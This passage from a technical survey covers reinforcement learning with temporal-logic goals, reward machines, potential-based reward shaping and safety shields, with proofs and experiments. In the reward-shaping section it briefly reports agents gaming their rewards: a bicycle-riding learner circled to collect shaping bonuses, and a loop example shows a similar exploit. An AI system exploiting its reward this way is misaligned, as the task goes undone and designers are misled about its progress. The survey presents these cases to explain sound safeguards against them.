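The proof for "eventually reach h" uses two MDPs in which the agent starts in a state g and has two actions, each of which leaves it in g with probability 1 − p. In the first MDP, when the agent leaves g, action 1 takes it to h and action 2 takes it to a dead end. In the second MDP, the actions are swapped. Until the agent first leaves g, it can't tell which MDP it is in, so it can only guess which action leads to h.

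The chance of staying in g for all N samples is (1 − p)ᴺ. A guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the two MDPs, so the learner's failure probability there is at least half of (1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be at most δ, we need

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 16 samples if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Any number of samples fixed in advance is too few if p is small enough. The bound holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without having to reach that state first.

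The same pair of MDPs is also a counterexample for "never enter the dead end". For other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a pattern of observations that satisfies the formula if it repeats forever, but that some later sequence could turn into a violation no matter how long it has repeated. They can also use a pattern that violates the formula if it repeats forever, but that some later sequence could always turn into a success. Every formula that isn't finitary has a pattern of at least one of these kinds. Yang and colleagues place that pattern in state g, so the agent again has to wait for a rare event to learn which action is right.

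Discounted rewards don't have this difficulty because events far in the future hardly affect the total, so small errors in the estimated probabilities cause only small errors in a policy's value. By contrast, the probability of satisfying "never collide" over an infinite run drops from one to zero if the collision probability per step rises from zero to one in a million.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety or reachability objectives. They also showed that no translation of these objectives into discounted rewards, even one that modifies the MDP, can guarantee that a policy with nearly the highest reward has nearly the highest chance of success. Such a translation would let existing PAC algorithms for discounted rewards solve the safety and reachability problems.

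Yang and colleagues ran several earlier algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt, on problems of this kind. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply. The algorithms may still work well on a particular robot, but nobody can infer from the theory alone that the policy is close to optimal, however long it was trained.

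### Formulas with deadlines

One response is to use only formulas that can be decided within a fixed number of steps. Derya Aksaray and colleagues based Q-learning rewards on STL in 2016, and Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta introduced TLTL, a version of LTL for runs that end, in 2017. In both cases the reward can come from the formula's robustness value, which measures how close a failed run came to success instead of only recording that it failed.

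This reward also distorts the goal because a policy can have a higher average margin and still fail more often. Suppose one policy always keeps 0.5 metres more than the required distance from obstacles. Another keeps 2 metres more in 90% of runs but comes 1 metre too close in the other 10%. Their average robustness values are 0.5 and 1.7, so the second policy earns more reward even though it sometimes breaks the rule. A reward of 1 for satisfaction and 0 for violation would rank them correctly but give the learner less guidance.

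Deadlines also have to suit the environment. If the door in the earlier example opens with probability 0.001 per step, it stays shut for 100 steps about 90% of the time. A robot trained to get through within 100 steps may therefore learn to take the riskier route, which succeeds 90% of the time.

### Bounds that use extra knowledge

The impossibility proof depends on p being arbitrarily small, so a learner with some information about the probabilities can have a guarantee. Yang and colleagues point to earlier algorithms that must be given the smallest nonzero transition probability, or the time until the MDP reaches a steady state. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a quantity called the ε-recurrence time, T. For a fixed policy, T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run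 enters a group of states it can never leave and visits each of them at least twice. For an MDP, T is the largest such number over all policies that choose an action from the current state alone. After T steps, the learner has usually seen how the run will behave forever.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. An action with fewer than k samples counts as unknown, and the algorithm assumes that it leads to certain success.
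2. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model.
3. It runs that policy for T steps in the real environment and updates the counts.
4. It stops when every action in every state that the policy can reach within T steps has k samples.

The optimism makes the policy explore, because unknown actions look attractive until the learner has tried them often enough. With N states, K actions and

k = ln(2NK/δ) · N²T² / (2ε²), rounded up,

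the final policy is within 6ε of the best success probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps on which the current policy is worse than 9ε from the best grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as N³KT³/ε⁴.

The guarantee requires many samples even for a tiny problem. Perez and colleagues tested a robot that had to visit two cells repeatedly while avoiding a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. For these values, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, and the program took about 40 minutes. The theorem guarantees a success probability within 0.3 of the best, with 90% confidence. Every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal, so many fewer samples would probably have been enough.

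The theorem also requires T as an input. If only the smallest nonzero transition probability p_min is known, T is at most

2N · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_minᴺ).

For 12 states and p_min = 0.2, this comes to more than 20 billion steps, while the true value in the test was 19. Knowing p_min is therefore enough to give a guarantee in principle, but that guarantee is rarely practical.

### Average rewards and reward machines

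Another response is to drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. How long a run takes to reach its goal then doesn't affect that average.

Translating a formula into a reward works best when the reward can depend on history. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 to express such rewards. A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a reward at each step instead of accepting or rejecting the run. It has a set of states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states, and a reward function for each state. Taking its product with the MDP turns the history-dependent reward into an ordinary one, which depends only on the current transition. A reward machine with only one state is already an ordinary reward function.

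For "eventually reach the goal", a machine with two states is enough. It gives a reward of 0 per step before the robot reaches the goal and 1 per step afterwards. A run that reaches the goal has a long-run average reward of 1, and any other run has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability of success, which is 1 for route A and 0.9 for route B. Alur and colleagues proved that machines of this kind preserve the best policies for all reachability and safety objectives. The automaton at the start of this section also becomes such a machine if it gives a reward of 1 per step in q₁ and 0 elsewhere.

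Formulas that require endless repetition are harder to turn into rewards. Alur and colleagues proved that for "G F b", which requires b to occur infinitely often, no reward machine that reads only the labels gives the right answer in every MDP. The problem is again that frequent visits earn more. For any such machine, there is an MDP in which a route certain to satisfy the formula reaches b so rarely that it earns less than a route that reaches b often but might fail. They left open whether a designer who knows a particular MDP's states and actions, but not its probabilities, could build a machine that works for it.

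*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) settled the question by showing that every omega-regular objective can be translated into a reward machine that preserves the best policies, which rewards without memory cannot do in general. It also proved that a learning algorithm for average rewards converges on the resulting MDPs, where the long-run average can depend on where a run settles. A learner can therefore find the best policy for any LTL formula in the limit. This is consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues, because convergence in the limit gives no guarantee about the policy's quality after any particular number of steps. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average rewards, for tasks that continue indefinitely.

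### One agent for many formulas

Each of these methods learns a policy for one formula, so a new formula requires a new product and new training. DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate presented in 2025, trains a single neural network for many formulas. It uses a formula's Büchi automaton to find sequences of observations that lead to acceptance, and the network learns to carry them out. In simulated tasks, the trained agent satisfied new formulas, including ones about infinite runs, without further training. It succeeded more often and in fewer steps than earlier agents of this type.

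The theorems above don't extend to these test results. Hahn and Bozkurt proved their results for the best policy on a finite product, and Q-learning is certain to converge to that policy only if it stores a separate estimate for every pair and action. A neural network that generalises from some formulas to others may not have a policy close to the best one for any of them. To get a guarantee for a new formula, a designer would have to verify the agent's policy on that formula's product, which again requires a model of the environment.

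## When does reward shaping leave the best policy unchanged?

A reward that comes only when a run satisfies a whole formula may come too rarely to learn from. Suppose a formula has four stages, and a robot that moves at random completes each with probability 1/10. It completes all four in about one episode out of 10,000. Until then, every episode returns zero, so the rewards provide no information about which actions are better. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives this need for many interactions as a reason to look for better ways of writing rewards.

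Reward shaping gives the agent extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as completing the first stage of a task. The agent may then learn to collect these rewards instead of doing the task.

### The bicycle that drove in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, since each lap earned reward while it was heading towards the goal and lost none while it was heading away.

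Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of four states that leads to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Going forward and back therefore gives a total of 1, and an agent that repeats this often enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

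The designer can fix this by subtracting the same 3 when the agent steps back. A step back then gives a reward of −4, and going forward and back gives −2 in total, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

### Differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that this repair works in general. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds the following extra reward to each move from s to s′:

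F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem says that the MDP with reward R + F has exactly the same optimal policies as the MDP with reward R. For endless runs with γ below 1 and a bounded Φ, we can prove it by adding up the extra rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. After N steps the sum is

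γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

As N grows, the first part shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return by the same amount and can't change how the policies rank.

The proof on Klassen's slides uses Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

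where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped MDP, so its optimal values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is equally close to optimal for the original one.

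Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a worse policy look best in some MDP. A designer who knows more about the MDP can safely make other changes, such as penalising actions they know are already worse than the best ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

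### A path through an automaton

Suppose the factory robot has to pick up a part and later deliver it. An automaton for this task starts in q₀, moves to q₁ at the pickup, and moves to "accept" at the delivery, which ends the episode. The potentials of these three states are 0, 5 and 0, in that order, and γ = 0.9. The table shows the path q₀, q₀, q₁, q₁, accept.

| Move | Extra reward | Discount | Discounted extra reward |
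|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ to q₀ | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q₀ to q₁ | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 0.9 | 4.05 |
| q₁ to q₁ | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | 0.81 | −0.405 |
| q₁ to accept | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 0.729 | −3.645 |

The discounted sum is 0, which equals −Φ(q₀), as the theorem requires. The robot gets 4.5 as soon as it picks up a part, long before its first delivery.

The −5 for delivering doesn't make delivery a worse choice, because the robot loses just as much by keeping the part forever. It loses 0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the original reward for a delivery is 1, then delivering at once from q₁ is worth −4 and never delivering is worth −5. Delivering is better by 1, as it was without shaping.

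F must include the discount factor to leave the best policy unchanged. If F is just Φ(s′) − Φ(s), keeping the part brings no penalty, while delivering it is still worth −4, so the best policy is to pick up the part and never deliver it. With the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues, the extra reward has to use whichever factor applies in the current state, or the terms won't cancel.

### Why the potential must be zero when an episode ends

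If an episode stops after N steps, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero, and it depends on the final state and therefore on the agent's actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates this with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent is in a state with a potential of 0, one step away from both goals, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. For any γ above 10/99, the agent prefers the first goal, even though its original reward is 0.

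Setting the potential to zero in the state where the episode stops leaves the best policy unchanged. Giving no extra reward on the last move, as Grześ had previously suggested, isn't enough, because the same difference in potential could occur one step earlier.

This includes episodes that stop because time runs out. Suppose the factory robot's episodes last at most four steps, and it still holds the part at the end. If q₁ keeps its potential of 5, the extra rewards for the path q₀, q₀, q₁, q₁, q₁ add up to 0.9⁴ × 5, or about 3.28. A delivery within the four steps earns at most 0.9, so the learner is better off keeping the part. If the potential is set to zero at the cut-off, the last extra reward is −5 instead of −0.5, and the sum is 0 again. q₁ can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without ending there.

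Even a constant potential can change which policy is best. With Φ = −10 everywhere and γ = 0.9, shaping adds a reward of 1 at every step. In an endless task, this adds the same discounted total of 10 to every policy's return, but in an episodic task, the agent gains more by making episodes last longer. Without discounting, giving every goal the same potential leaves the best policy unchanged as long as every run ends at a goal.

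With several agents, a wrong final potential can create a new Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Grześ gives the example of a two-step game for two agents with outcomes of 10, 9 and −10. A large enough potential on the −10 outcome makes it an equilibrium, which it wasn't in the original game.

### Reading potentials off an automaton

The automaton can supply the potential, because its states record how much of the task remains. *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, by Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2017), adds automata for LTL formulas over finite runs to an MDP and uses them to shape the reward. PROST, a planner that searches ahead by sampling possible futures, found better solutions with this shaping. The same approach works for reward machines, which Camacho and colleagues recommend in their 2019 paper for representing such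 rewards.

A simple choice of potential is minus the number of automaton moves still needed to reach acceptance. For the factory robot, the potential is −2 in q₀, −1 in q₁ and 0 at acceptance, so the final potential is zero without special treatment. On the same path as before, the extra rewards are 0.2, 1.1, 0.1 and 1, and their discounted sum is 2. The pickup and the delivery now both earn a clearly positive reward.

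For formulas that require a task to be repeated forever, the count restarts after each acceptance. When the office robot must keep visiting two offices forever, the potential is −2 when both visits remain, −1 when one remains and 0 in the accepting state. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is −1.8 for starting a new round, 1.1 for the first visit and 1 for the second.

Counting automaton moves ignores how long each one takes. The pickup may be two steps away or two hundred, and until it happens the robot gets 0.2 per step wherever it goes. A potential can also include the robot's position. Klassen's slides describe a grid where an agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is

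Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. With t = 40, it rises from −36 with no flags to −4 with all four. For a plain grid without flags, where a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time, the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Both formulas estimate the optimal value of each state. If the estimate were perfect, the optimal value of every state in the shaped MDP would be zero, and a learner would only have to look one step ahead. In practice the estimate is imperfect, because finding the exact optimal values would already solve the task.

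Proofs may be another source of potentials. Pnueli described how a liveness proof can use a number that falls at every step until the goal is reached. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* proposes including such a measure of progress in the reward, but only sketches the idea and reports no experiments. The theorem applies if the designer uses the negative of this number as a potential, but not if the number is simply added to the reward.

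### What shaping changes during learning

Shaping with a potential function Φ leaves the best policy unchanged, but it gives the learner a first guess that changes the order in which it tries actions. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-value estimates are higher by Φ.

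Two potentials that both leave the best policy unchanged can therefore affect learning very differently. With the potentials −2, −1 and 0, standing still in q₀ gives a reward of 0.2. A learner whose estimates all start at zero will soon rate standing still above actions it has never tried, and it will make progress only if it sometimes acts at random. In Wiewiora's terms, it started with a guess of −2 for a state whose true value can't be below 0. With the potentials 0, 5 and 0, standing still in q₁ gives a reward of −0.5, so the learner keeps trying other actions there.

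Like the algorithm of Perez and colleagues, R-max learns a model of the MDP and is optimistic about anything it hasn't sampled enough. Its planned runs stop at the first such unknown state. Grześ shows that if unknown states have a potential of zero, shaping doesn't affect what R-max explores. Potentials of zero or more in those states keep the algorithm's guarantees and direct it to the more promising unknown states first. An earlier proof required the potential to be at least the true value in every state, which is harder to arrange, but Grześ traced that requirement to an error in a formula.

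### Tasks that never end

For tasks that continue indefinitely, a designer may prefer to maximise the average reward per step. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, extended shaping to this setting with potentials that depend on both the state and the action:

F = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a),

where a* is the best action in s′ under the original reward. If the agent always takes the best action, the terms cancel as before, and after n steps only the difference between the last potential and the first remains. Divided by n, it goes to zero, so the average reward of the best policy doesn't change.

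Other policies can gain, however. Suppose a single state has two actions. Action a earns 1 and has potential 1, while b earns 0 and has potential −1. Action a gets no extra reward, but b gets 1 − (−1) = 2 every time, so b is the better action under the shaped reward. Jiang and colleagues therefore learn values Q̂ = Q* − Φ and choose the action with the highest Q̂ + Φ, instead of looking for the best policy of the shaped task. In the example, Q* is 0 for a and −1 for b, so Q̂ is −1 for a and 0 for b, and adding Φ back makes a the higher-valued action again.

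The extra reward depends on a*, which the learner doesn't know, so in practice it uses its current estimates. The theorem shows that the right values solve the learning equations, but not that learning with these estimates reaches those values.

The potential comes from a safety formula that the designer offers as advice. For example, a cleaning robot might get the formula "always keep the human visible", because rubbish tends to appear near people. Software first finds every state-action pair from which the robot can avoid ever violating the formula, whatever the human does. These pairs get a constant potential, such as 1, and all others get a lower one, such as minus the distance to the nearest good state. The robot may still ignore the advice if that brings more reward.

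### Learning speed with good and bad advice

Jiang and colleagues compared a learner that used shaping with one that did not and one that was never allowed to violate the advice. The table summarises their learning curves, which are averages over 100 runs for the cleaning and grid tasks.

| Task and advice | Accurate advice | Inaccurate advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, "always stay in the kitchen" | Strict learner best from the start; shaping soon caught up; both much faster than no shaping | Dirt also in the corridor: strict learner missed it, shaping learned to clean there too |
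| Cleaning, "always keep the human visible" | Strict learner best; the other two stayed below the optimum | Best policy stays in the corridor: strict learner failed to find it, shaping started ahead of no shaping |
| Balancing a pole on a cart, "keep the cart in range" | Shaping and strict learner both much better than no shaping | Range given as ±2 instead of ±2.4: shaping better than strict learner |
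| 6 × 6 grid, "move only down or right" | Strict learner best | Wall added: strict learner fell short, shaping still faster than no shaping |

On the grid, the potential from the formula did about as well as a hand-made one based on distance to the goal. These results support using a formula as advice when it may be wrong, but the tasks are small, and the inaccurate advice was still partly right in each. Jiang and colleagues leave the study of deliberately misleading advice to later work.

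### Where the theorem stops

Manganaris and colleagues describe methods that use specifications to learn more complex tasks, to learn faster or to improve safety. Potential-based shaping is mainly a way to learn faster. The theorem guarantees that the optimal policies of the given reward stay optimal, so any fault in that reward stays too. At γ = 0.9, for example, the earlier route A, which always succeeds, was worth 0.35, and route B, which sometimes fails, was worth 0.81. A potential of 5 at the start lowers both values by 5, to −4.65 and −4.19, so route B still has the higher value.

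Extra rewards also can't distinguish success from failure when both end the episode, because the final potential is zero in each case. With the potentials −2, −1 and 0, a robot carrying a part gets the same extra reward of 1 for driving into a hazard as for delivering, so only the original reward distinguishes the two.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the learner will find the best policy. In the cleaning task with accurate advice about the human, the shaped learner stayed below the optimum because it kept taking exploratory actions, which sometimes made it lose sight of the human. A poor potential can slow learning by drawing the agent towards the wrong states.

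Reward shaping doesn't in principle make exploration safer, because the agent receives a penalty only after it has acted. Mitsch suggests basing rewards on a safety margin computed from a formal model. The margin turns negative when an action will inevitably lead to an unsafe state unless a safe fallback replaces that action. The learner then gets a warning before the accident happens, but stopping the action still requires a shield or a similar filter.

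## How does a shield keep a learner safe?

A shield can stop a dangerous action before the learner takes it, but only if it has a model of how the environment may respond. It requires no information about how the learner works.

### Guarding a circuit

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. A shield is a small circuit attached to the design. It monitors the design's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break one of a few critical properties. An algorithm builds the shield from those properties alone.

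In the main example from Bloem and colleagues, a controller sets the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads may never both have green. Both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Both must also have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A shield that always showed red to both roads would satisfy all three rules, but no traffic would move. Bloem and colleagues therefore require minimum interference as well as correctness, which means the shield may change an output only when it has to, and as little as possible.

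Bloem and colleagues planted a bug in a traffic-light controller that, in a rare situation, made it switch green straight from the farm road to the highway. The shield showed red to both roads for one step and then let the controller's signals through again. It could also have left the farm road green, which is legal, but then it would have had to correct the next signal too. They call a shield k-stabilizing if it needs at most k steps in a row to recover from a violation. The traffic-light shield is 1-stabilizing.

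### The water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. A learner's action may cause an accident several steps later, so the shield also uses an abstraction of the environment, a finite automaton that allows everything the real environment can do, and possibly more. The automaton contains no rewards or probabilities.

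Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out in any case. The tank may never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new position for at least three seconds. In LTL, part of the specification is

G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) and G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close)),

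and a matching formula covers opening. The software turns the specification into an automaton with six states, which record the valve's position and how long it has been there. The abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre. Combining the two gives 600 pairs, and two extra states bring the total to 602. One extra state stands for a violation of the specification, and the other for behaviour that the abstraction rules out.

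Alshiekh and colleagues treat these 602 states as the states of a two-player game. The environment picks how the water level changes within the limits, and the system picks the valve's position. The system wins if the game never reaches a violation.

An algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the violations. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the system does, the environment can cause a violation or a move to a marked state. It repeats this until it finds no more dangerous states. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system can stay safe forever. The winning region is an inductive invariant, like the safe set of a barrier function.

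Take a tank with 3 litres whose valve has been open for at least three seconds. May the learner close it?

1. Suppose the valve has been closed for two seconds and 1 litre is left. Opening it breaks the three-second rule, and keeping it closed may empty the tank. The state is dangerous.
2. Suppose the valve has been closed for one second and 2 litres are left. Opening it breaks the rule again, and keeping it closed may lead to the state in step 1. This state is dangerous too.
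3. With 3 litres and an open valve, closing it may lead to the state in step 2, so the shield blocks "close". Keeping the valve open is safe, because at least as much water flows in as out.

The tank might not have run dry, since the outflow can be zero, but the shield has to allow for the worst case. The table gives all the limits, in whole litres, for a valve that has been open or closed for at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues give the limits for opening and closing, and the other two follow from the same rules.

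| Valve now | Level | Blocked action | What could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 3 or less | Close | The tank loses 3 litres in three seconds and runs dry. |
| Closed | 1 | Keep closed | The tank runs dry in the next second. |
| Closed | 94 or more | Open | The tank gains 6 litres in three seconds and reaches 100. |
| Open | 98 or more | Keep open | The tank gains 2 litres in the next second and reaches 100. |

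### What the shield guarantees

If the abstraction covers everything the real environment does, the run satisfies the safety specification at every step, including the first steps of training. This holds for any learning algorithm, however poor its current policy. The shield always has a safe action available, because every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the run there. If the starting state is outside the winning region, no shield with this guarantee exists, and the designer has to weaken the specification.

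The guarantee ends when the environment does something the abstraction rules out. Suppose a faulty pipe lets in 5 litres in one second. The game then moves to the second extra state, where the system counts as the winner whatever happens next, so the shield allows every action from then on. Alshiekh and colleagues build the game this way because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. An engineer could use the same event to trigger an alarm or an emergency stop.

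The shield also has to know the current state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues object that shields generally assume perfect sensing, which real machines don't have. A shield can work with partial observations by allowing only actions that are safe in every state the machine might be in, but it then blocks more actions.

Like barrier functions, shields mainly enforce safety and don't guarantee progress (liveness). Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a partial remedy. A shield can keep a drone out of states from which it can no longer reach its destination, for example because the battery is too low. If the drone also keeps taking occasional random actions, it will eventually arrive.

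### Before or after the learner

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. More recent papers call these pre-shielding and post-shielding.

A preemptive shield lets the learner choose among the safe actions, but the learning algorithm must be able to handle a list of allowed actions that changes at every step. Some common algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that can. A post-posed shield works with almost any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns.

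When a shield replaces an action, the learner can credit the reward to the wrong action. Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the learner chooses "open", and the shield keeps the valve closed. The learner should credit the reward to "keep closed", the action the system carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of also updating the estimate for "open". One is to penalise it, so that the learner finds out the action is unsafe without carrying it out. The other is to give it the same reward as the replacement, so that the learner treats choosing "open" here as harmless, which is correct while the shield is in place.

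A basic post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, which may be a poor choice for the task. If the learner instead submits a ranked list of actions, the shield can use the first safe one.

For both placements, Alshiekh and colleagues show that an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This requires two conditions:

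- The learner must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. At 95 litres, the shield blocks "open" if the valve is closed but allows it to stay open if it has already been open for three seconds. A learner that saw only the water level would find that the same action at the same level had different effects. It can do without the shield's state if the current observation always determines which actions are safe.
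- The shield's rule for replacing actions must stay fixed. It may pick at random, but the probabilities can't change over time. A shield that adapts during training breaks this condition.

The learner then converges to the best policy that the shield permits. If the abstraction is coarse, the shield may block a better policy that is safe in the real environment.

### Early experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks. In two of them, a robot moved around a grid and had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall. In the smaller grid, it also had to avoid staying too long on a bomb, and in the larger one, it had to avoid a moving opponent.

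| Task | Time to build the shield | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | 2 s | Penalties for violations during training | No violations, faster learning |
| 15 × 9 grid | 0.6 s | Penalties for violations; best path not found | No violations; best path found in one setting |
| Car driving around a block | 2 s | Still crashing at the end of training | No crashes, faster learning |
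| Seaquest, a submarine video game | not reported | Similar score | Similar score, no violations |
| Water tank | under 1 s | Best policy found | Best policy found much sooner |

On the larger grid, the learner found the best path only when it submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for actions the shield corrected. Otherwise, it settled on a worse path. On the smaller grid, a learner with large penalties and no shield never reached the highest reward, so penalties were a poor substitute for the shield.

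In the Seaquest experiment, the shield had an unusual advantage because it read the submarine's depth, oxygen and passengers directly from the simulator, while the learner saw only the screen. A real submarine would need sensors for these.

Könighofer and colleagues added a test with two drones on a grid. One learned to deliver packages, and its shield assumed that the other was trying to hit it. The shielded drone never collided and learned in a fraction of the time it took without a shield, probably because it no longer had to learn the hardest part of the task. The unshielded drone collided many times but eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. These results all come from researchers who helped develop shields, and the tasks are simple enough to model exactly or almost exactly.

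### Bounding the risk instead

The two-player game treats unlikely events the same as common ones. In another example by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone flies north past a building three columns to its east, and any gust may push it northeast. Three gusts in a row would blow it into the building, so the absolute shield classifies its position as dangerous. If each gust had a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 8,000.

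Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed probabilistic shields for such cases in 2020. These use an MDP with known probabilities and block an action only if its risk is above a threshold ε. The risk is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps if the agent takes this action now and the safest available actions afterwards. Let r_h(s) be the lowest possible risk from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and r₀(s) is 0 for every other state. For longer horizons, the software computes

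r_h(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · r_(h−1)(s′),

where the sum covers all next states s′. The sum for a single action a is that action's risk, and the shield compares it with ε. The computation takes time proportional to the numbers of states, actions and steps.

The limit of h steps is necessary because even a tiny constant risk per step makes an accident certain over an infinite run. Without the limit, a probabilistic shield would have to be almost as strict as an absolute one. Designers can set h to the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

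A threshold on each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run to ε. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a chain of states in which action A is always safe and action B has a 10% risk of disaster. The specification allows a total risk of 10% over four steps. The shield computes the risk of B as

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1,

because the agent could choose A from then on. It therefore allows B. But at the next step it does the same calculation again and allows B again. An agent that chooses B four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

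An absolute shield doesn't have this problem, because a safe action always leads to a state where the agent is as safe as before. A probabilistic shield could limit the total risk by tracking the risks already taken and allowing B only once. Könighofer and colleagues note that such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, because they restrict the agent for past risks even when nothing went wrong. Forbidding B altogether would work in this example, but in other MDPs that approach can block every action even though a safe enough policy exists. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) continues research on probabilistic guarantees.

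In the experiment on probabilistic shields, a drone had to deliver a package past buildings while wind displaced it with 5% probability. The shields used a 20-step lookahead.

| Shield | Learned route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | Most violations in training |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, at a slightly greater distance | Fewer violations, fastest learning and highest reward |
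| ε = 0 | Long way round the buildings | Fewest violations, lower final reward |

The middle row suggests that a small permitted risk can be better for learning than either extreme. But the best threshold depends on the task and on how much harm an accident would do, so these values aren't a general rule.

### Continuous states and actions

A game with 602 states is easy to solve, but a robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values. The simplest solution is to divide the states into cells and treat each cell as one state of the game. Alshiekh and colleagues did this very coarsely for the car. The shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by 7.5 degrees, so a quarter turn takes 12 steps and brings it less than 25 pixels closer to a wall ahead, which makes 60 pixels enough room to turn away.

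Coarse cells make a shield block safe actions more often. Suppose a robot moves along a line and must not pass position 1. At 0.8, a step of 0.2 is safe. But if the shield can only place the robot in the cell between 0.75 and 1, it blocks the step, because the step might take the robot to 1.2. Smaller cells would help, but their number grows quickly with the number of state variables.

With continuous actions, a shield also can't list every safe action, but a post-posed shield needs to find only one. If the robot at 0.8 proposes a step of 0.5, the shield can project it onto the nearest safe action, a step of 0.2, or switch to a fallback such as stopping. Projection stays closer to the proposed action, which matters if stopping would prevent the robot from finishing its task.

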